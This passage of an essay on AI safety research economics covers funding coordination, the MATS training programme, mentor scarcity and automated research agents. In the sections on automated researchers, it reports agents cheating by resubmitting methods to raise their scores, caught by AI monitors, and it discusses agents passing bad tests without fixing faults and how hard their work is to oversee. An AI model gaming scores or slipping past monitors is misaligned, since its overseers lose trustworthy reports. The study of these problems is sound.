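Demis Hassabis has supported a more ambitious idea, an international laboratory modelled on CERN. Countries would pay into a common budget by an agreed formula, and the laboratory would publish its results for everyone. The formula addresses free riding between governments, because without one each country can leave safety research to the others, as the five developers did in the earlier example.

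If the laboratory did only safety research, it would need companies to let it study their advanced models. It could avoid this by training its own, but it would then have to keep up with the companies. Unless governments made the laboratory replace them, it would become another competitor, and its managers would feel the same pressure to move people from safety to capability research.

The comparison with CERN also has limits. Physicists share an accelerator because no university could afford one and it can't be split into smaller useful parts. Some safety experiments on the largest models have the same constraints, but a great deal of safety research needs only modest computing and can be done in many places at once. CERN's physicists were not working on discoveries that companies were racing to sell. If a laboratory of several hundred people recruited most of them from universities and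 non-profits, the world would gain much less than the work of several hundred extra researchers.

The Alignment Project, a single fund supported by British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, achieves part of the same aim more cheaply and without moving researchers.

### One plan or many separate bets

The best case for central direction is that some useful work will never get done if researchers and organizations each choose their own projects. This work includes maintaining shared tests, repeating other people's experiments and joining a team that needs one more person to be useful. A central funder can pay for these jobs, and can put 50 people on one problem if ten would achieve nothing.

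Coordination among funders can also stop harmful projects. Suppose a proposal would mainly help developers build more capable models, and each funder has a 10% chance of mistaking it for good safety research. A single funder would pay for it 10% of the time, but with five independent funders, the chance that at least one pays is about 41%. If Ngo is right that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance AI capabilities, this is a serious argument against letting the most enthusiastic funder decide whether each project goes ahead.

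Independent funding decisions make most sense when nobody knows which agenda will work, as in much of AI safety. A central panel tends to favour projects that most of its members understand and approve of. In the 1920s, a panel of leading geologists would probably have judged Alexander du Toit's research on continental drift a waste of money. With several funders, a researcher with an unpopular idea needs to convince only one of them.

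A bad grant for theoretical work or for research on how to test models usually only wastes money. In these areas, the field is better off with several funders who disagree, because having only a one-in-400 chance of missing a good project is worth some waste. A shared veto is worth having for work that could do lasting harm, such as developing methods that could make the next model much more capable.

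Funders can also share information without sharing their judgements. If each published its grants as soon as it made them, the others could avoid paying for a test that already had funding. They should be slower to share their rejections and reviewers' scores. A grantmaker who hears that three others have turned a project down will be tempted to do the same without reading it closely, and the chance of missing a good project rises back towards 30%.

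## Remedies that enlarge the supply of research labour

Training programmes, and now AI systems that do research themselves, could give the field many more researchers, whereas better coordination makes better use of those it already has. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that alignment has far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. More researchers would get more done, but they might crowd into the same organizations and agendas as before.

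In the example of ten researchers and two agendas, adding researchers reduces the loss from poor allocation. When ten credit-seeking researchers choose their own agendas, the field loses about 5% of the solutions it could expect. With twenty, the loss is under 2%, because both agendas are then close to the most they can yield. Adding ten people who choose no better than the first ten raises the expected number of solutions from 0.958 to about 1.15, while a perfect split of the original ten would raise it only to 1.010.

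Free riding, by contrast, persists when the supply of researchers grows. The five developers hire 100 safety researchers however many people are qualified, unless the extra supply lowers salaries. If salaries halve, they hire 200, but the number they would jointly want also doubles, from 500 to 1,000, so they still employ only a fifth of that number.

### What a training programme does

MATS has trained more than 527 researchers since late 2021. Its fellows spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London working on a project with an experienced mentor. MATS gives each fellow $1,250 a week to live on and $2,000 a week for compute. It also provides housing and a research manager who helps plan the project and keep it progressing. It admits over 80% of fellows to an extension of six to twelve months.

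About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS programme and about 120, or one in 18, received offers, according to an unsigned analysis of MATS data. MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded a safety start-up that is still active. These are good results, but applicants strong enough to be selected might well have entered the field anyway.

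The same analysis includes a voluntary survey answered by 123 alumni, who were probably more successful than those who did not respond. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, while a stronger CV may only move one applicant ahead of another for the same job, although employers also benefit if it helps them pick the right person.

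The survey can't establish how many alumni join developers. The analysis gives the share of respondents at AI safety organisations as 50% to 80% or more across cohorts in its text, but 83% to 100% in its table. The table also lists every respondent from the latest cohort as working at a leading AI company, so the categories must overlap.

A programme also influences which agendas grow, because fellows mostly learn what their mentors do. MATS can move dozens of people between agendas without asking anyone to give up a job, which few other organisations can do. For its winter 2025 cohort, it deliberately reduced the share of interpretability and increased that of evaluations, oversight and control.

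Admissions rules can work in the other direction. In summer 2026, MATS scored applicants for its experimental track partly on research skill, and reduced that part of the score by 40% if their experience was distant from the projects they had applied for. A physicist who scored 90 would have counted as 54, behind someone with a score of 60 from closely related work. This is a reasonable way to find people who will be productive within 12 weeks. It also favours those who resemble the researchers the field already has, and Wentworth wanted the field to recruit physicists. (MATS has a separate track for theory.)

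### Why mentors stay scarce

Twelve weeks of training can turn a good programmer into a useful junior researcher, but not into one with five years' experience. Growth also lowers the share of researchers who are experienced. If the number of technical researchers rises by 21% a year, at most 39% of them can have been in the field for five years, even if nobody ever leaves. At 50% a year the limit is 13%. A recruitment drive therefore leaves fewer senior people for each beginner who needs them for several years before it increases the supply of senior people.

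A lack of people willing to teach does not seem to be the main obstacle to training more researchers. For winter 2025, 87 people applied to be MATS mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total. MATS ran the programme with about 40 mentors and 80 fellows. Money and office space may have set the limit, or too few applicants may have met the standard of the advisory board that helped choose the mentors. If the second explanation is right, more funding would mostly pay for worse supervision.

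Research managers can let each mentor take on more fellows. Suppose a mentor has four hours a week for fellows and each fellow needs two. She can take two fellows alone, or four if a manager covers one of each fellow's two hours. A good manager doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher, so people could move into this work without much loss to research. But managers who know the field well enough are among the hardest people to hire.

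### A pipeline built for researchers

Most fellowships select for research ability, so people who would be good at running an organisation, raising money or working with legislators have fewer ways to enter the field. This becomes a problem for organisations as they grow. If a research director spends half her week on contracts and payroll, hiring an operations manager would free that time for research, which may be worth more than hiring another junior researcher. Advertisements for non-research jobs can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom know the field well enough, and research fellowships are the usual way to learn it.

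Rewards add to the imbalance. In most industries, people compete to become managers because managers earn more and have higher status. Founding an AI safety organisation carries a great deal of risk for little extra reward, so researchers who could do it have good reason to stay in research. This account rests largely on the impressions of people who hire and train staff, and nobody has published a good count of unfilled leadership posts.

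The main reply is that research training produces leaders too. The best evidence is that 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded start-ups. Thomas Larsen did technical research at MATS before founding the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, believes it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

Hobbhahn's explanation, however, is that founders need to know and trust each other, and the fellowship let them see how others worked. A programme for operations or policy staff could do the same. These founders show that some researchers can lead, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether selecting for research skill is a good way to find leaders. Each researcher who becomes a founder also leaves one fewer person doing research.

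Programmes have begun to widen the range of careers they support. In 2026, MATS opened a track for people who want to start organisations or build the field, on the grounds that the bottleneck is "increasingly organizational". Alumni of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, have gone on to the US Senate, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. GovAI plans to also support careers outside research and policy.

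### Who pays for training

Training is partly a public good. Only one employer at a time can have the trained researcher, but that may not be the one that paid to train her. Suppose training costs 30 and makes her worth 50 more to any employer, and there is an even chance that she leaves for another employer afterwards. Her first employer can expect a return of only 25 on the 30 it spends, so it doesn't train her, even though the field would gain a net 20.

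A beginner could in principle pay for her own training by accepting a low salary while she learns. Few can afford this in Berkeley or London, and those who can aren't necessarily the best researchers.

MATS, a charity, fills this gap in training. Its stipend and compute allowance come to $39,000 per fellow over 12 weeks, not counting housing, meals, offices and staff. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are among the employers that hire its alumni. If these companies would otherwise have trained their own recruits, MATS is partly paying their costs, but it adds to the total amount of training if they would have waited for someone else to do it.

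Employers benefit from letting their staff mentor fellows because they can watch the fellows work for three months before making an offer, which is valuable when hiring mistakes are expensive. Two fellows whom Evan Hubinger supervised later joined Anthropic, where he also works.

A programme could recover more of its costs by charging employers for each fellow they hire. Developers would then pay for a benefit they now receive free, but the programme would earn most by sending people to the richest employers. Charging only developers would spare universities, non-profits and governments the fee, but it would give the programme even more reason to favour developers. A flat yearly contribution from each developer, however many fellows it hired, would remove that reason, though each developer might leave the others to pay.

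### Automated researchers on problems with a score

AI systems could increase the supply of research labour much faster than any fellowship. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to reduce ten faults in small AI models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request).

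Five agents worked in parallel on each fault. Each one read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. The agents never saw the test questions, and methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

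For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved the model's results on a test not disclosed to the agents. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience and had up to eight hours each to work. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150.

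Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct contest. The people had to submit an idea without testing it, whereas the agents could try something, see the score and try again. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it overstates how good the method is. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of around 3 points, the top scorer would look about 8 points better than it was.

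On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human researchers averaged 20%. But in its summary, Anthropic puts the best automated method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal. Most of the difference between the two averages comes from comparing the agents' best work with the average person's.

Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own directions. Human ideas may therefore add little as starting points on problems like these, which counts against the expectation that people will keep choosing the directions.

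### Automated researchers on open questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a harder task. For each of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, an agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to investigate the central question. The original authors then marked the resulting papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

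The agents did all the engineering. They fixed broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and started from hypotheses much like the authors' own. But they abandoned the ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again.

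Two papers are a small sample, and their authors knew that an AI system had written the work they were marking. They might also have preferred their own approach. In a repeat of one experiment, a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers.

Both studies mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference in models can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. The standards differed, since a publishable paper is harder to produce than a method that beats an untested idea. The agents also ran in different software. But the most obvious difference is that agents in the first study learned within an hour or so whether they were making progress, while those in the second had to judge for themselves.

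### Compute and checking become scarce

Cheap labour does less to correct a race than one might expect. In the race example, a safety researcher costs a developer 1 in salary and 1 in lost lead, and the developers employ 50. Suppose agents do the same work for 0.1. The chips they use could have run capability research instead, so the lost lead may still be 1. The developers then stop when

100/*S* = 1.1, so *S* is about 91.

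Labour has become ten times cheaper, but safety research hasn't even doubled, while the amount the developers would jointly want has risen from 500 to 5,000. Their share of that amount falls from a tenth to less than a fiftieth because compute now limits safety research, and they still have the same reason to use it on the race. Outside bodies would also gain from cheap agents, but only to the extent that they can pay for experiments.

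People also have to check what the agents produce. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods. A person who spent an hour on each would need 40 working weeks, so Chen and colleagues used other AI systems to monitor the agents. The monitors found 39 cases of cheating, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. That is a low rate, but they note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

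Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated alignment research will be hardest to check where checking matters most. Much alignment research depends on judgements that people make badly, such as whether good behaviour in a test is any evidence of how a far more capable system will behave. If developers train agents on human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Agents built from the same model may also share blind spots, so a hundred studies that agree can provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones.

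In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment research the first sign of one could be a dangerous system already in use. Bowkis and colleagues base their argument on how alignment research works and have no example of an automated programme that failed this way. Their list of hard-to-supervise tasks includes deciding which research directions deserve resources. If they are right, agents could supply a great deal of labour, but people might still have to decide where it should go.

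### More projects, less finished

AI assistance also changes which projects people choose. In *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) model a researcher who wants to produce the most value per month over a long career. She first spends time finding out how valuable a project is, then either drops it or develops it. They assume that the AI system makes no mistakes and costs almost nothing.

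| What AI speeds up | Share of projects she develops | How thoroughly she develops each |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether a project is promising | Smaller | Less |
| Chores that publication requires | Larger | Less |
| Optional improvements, such as extra checks | Could rise or fall | More |

In the first two cases, she gets less thorough because she now gives up more progress on her next project for each extra month she spends on an old one.

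Suppose all projects are equally valuable, she needs four months to explore each one, and development brings steadily diminishing returns, with *t* months yielding a share 1 − e^(−*t*/4) of a project's value. Her total output is then highest if she develops each project for 4.6 months, which yields 68% of its value. If AI cuts exploration to one month, she should stop developing each project after 2.5 months, with 47% of its value. Her total output rises by about two thirds, but each project is less complete.

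That trade-off would be good in many subjects, but it is worse in safety research if a half-tested safeguard gives people false confidence. The third row of the table suggests a partial remedy, which is to use AI tools for replication and extra checks rather than to produce new papers faster.

Agents can also duplicate each other's work. Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima (2026) point out in *MACC* that many agents without a shared record may run the same experiments repeatedly, using more and more compute and energy. If 100 agents each pick one of 100 experiments at random, they will cover only about 63 of them on average. Oyama and colleagues propose a shared board where agents post their settings and results and earn rewards for reproducing each other's findings, but they haven't tested it yet.

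Chen and colleagues found limited evidence that sharing results helps. When they removed the forum where agents read each other's results on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though this compares only one run with the forum to one without it. But those agents all worked for the same team. Rival developers would have to agree to share a forum, and they would often be least willing to post their most useful results.

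A shared record doesn't guarantee variety, either. On sycophancy, the agents avoided exact repetition, but 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, which was already prominent in the literature.

### Problems that are easy to score

Automation makes progress cheapest on problems that already have a good test. A funder who compares results per dollar will see agents improve scores on jailbreaks and sycophancy every week, but very little from a theorist whose work can't be scored. Wentworth thought researchers were already choosing problems because they were easy to work on, rather than because they mattered most. Agents would let the field do far more work on those easier problems, and could make them look like an even better use of money.

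It makes sense for human researchers to move to problems without a reliable score as AI agents take on those with one. Suppose a researcher can do 3 units of good a year on a problem with a reliable score or 2 on one without. If agents can do nearly all of the first kind of work, she may add only 0.5 there, so she should move to the second. Whether she does depends on whether her employer and funder accept slower and less measurable progress.

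Some of the best human work may be in preparing problems for AI agents to work on. Chen and colleagues suggest building tools that turn a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a realistic test, which agents could then work on cheaply. If the test is bad, however, the agents will get very good at passing it without necessarily fixing the fault.

Automation may also weaken the training of future checkers. Beginners have usually learned by running experiments and fixing code, which the agents in both studies did well. An employer saves money by giving that work to agents, and loses little if it can later hire an experienced researcher elsewhere. But if every employer does this, beginners will not get the training they need to become the experienced researchers that employers later want to hire.
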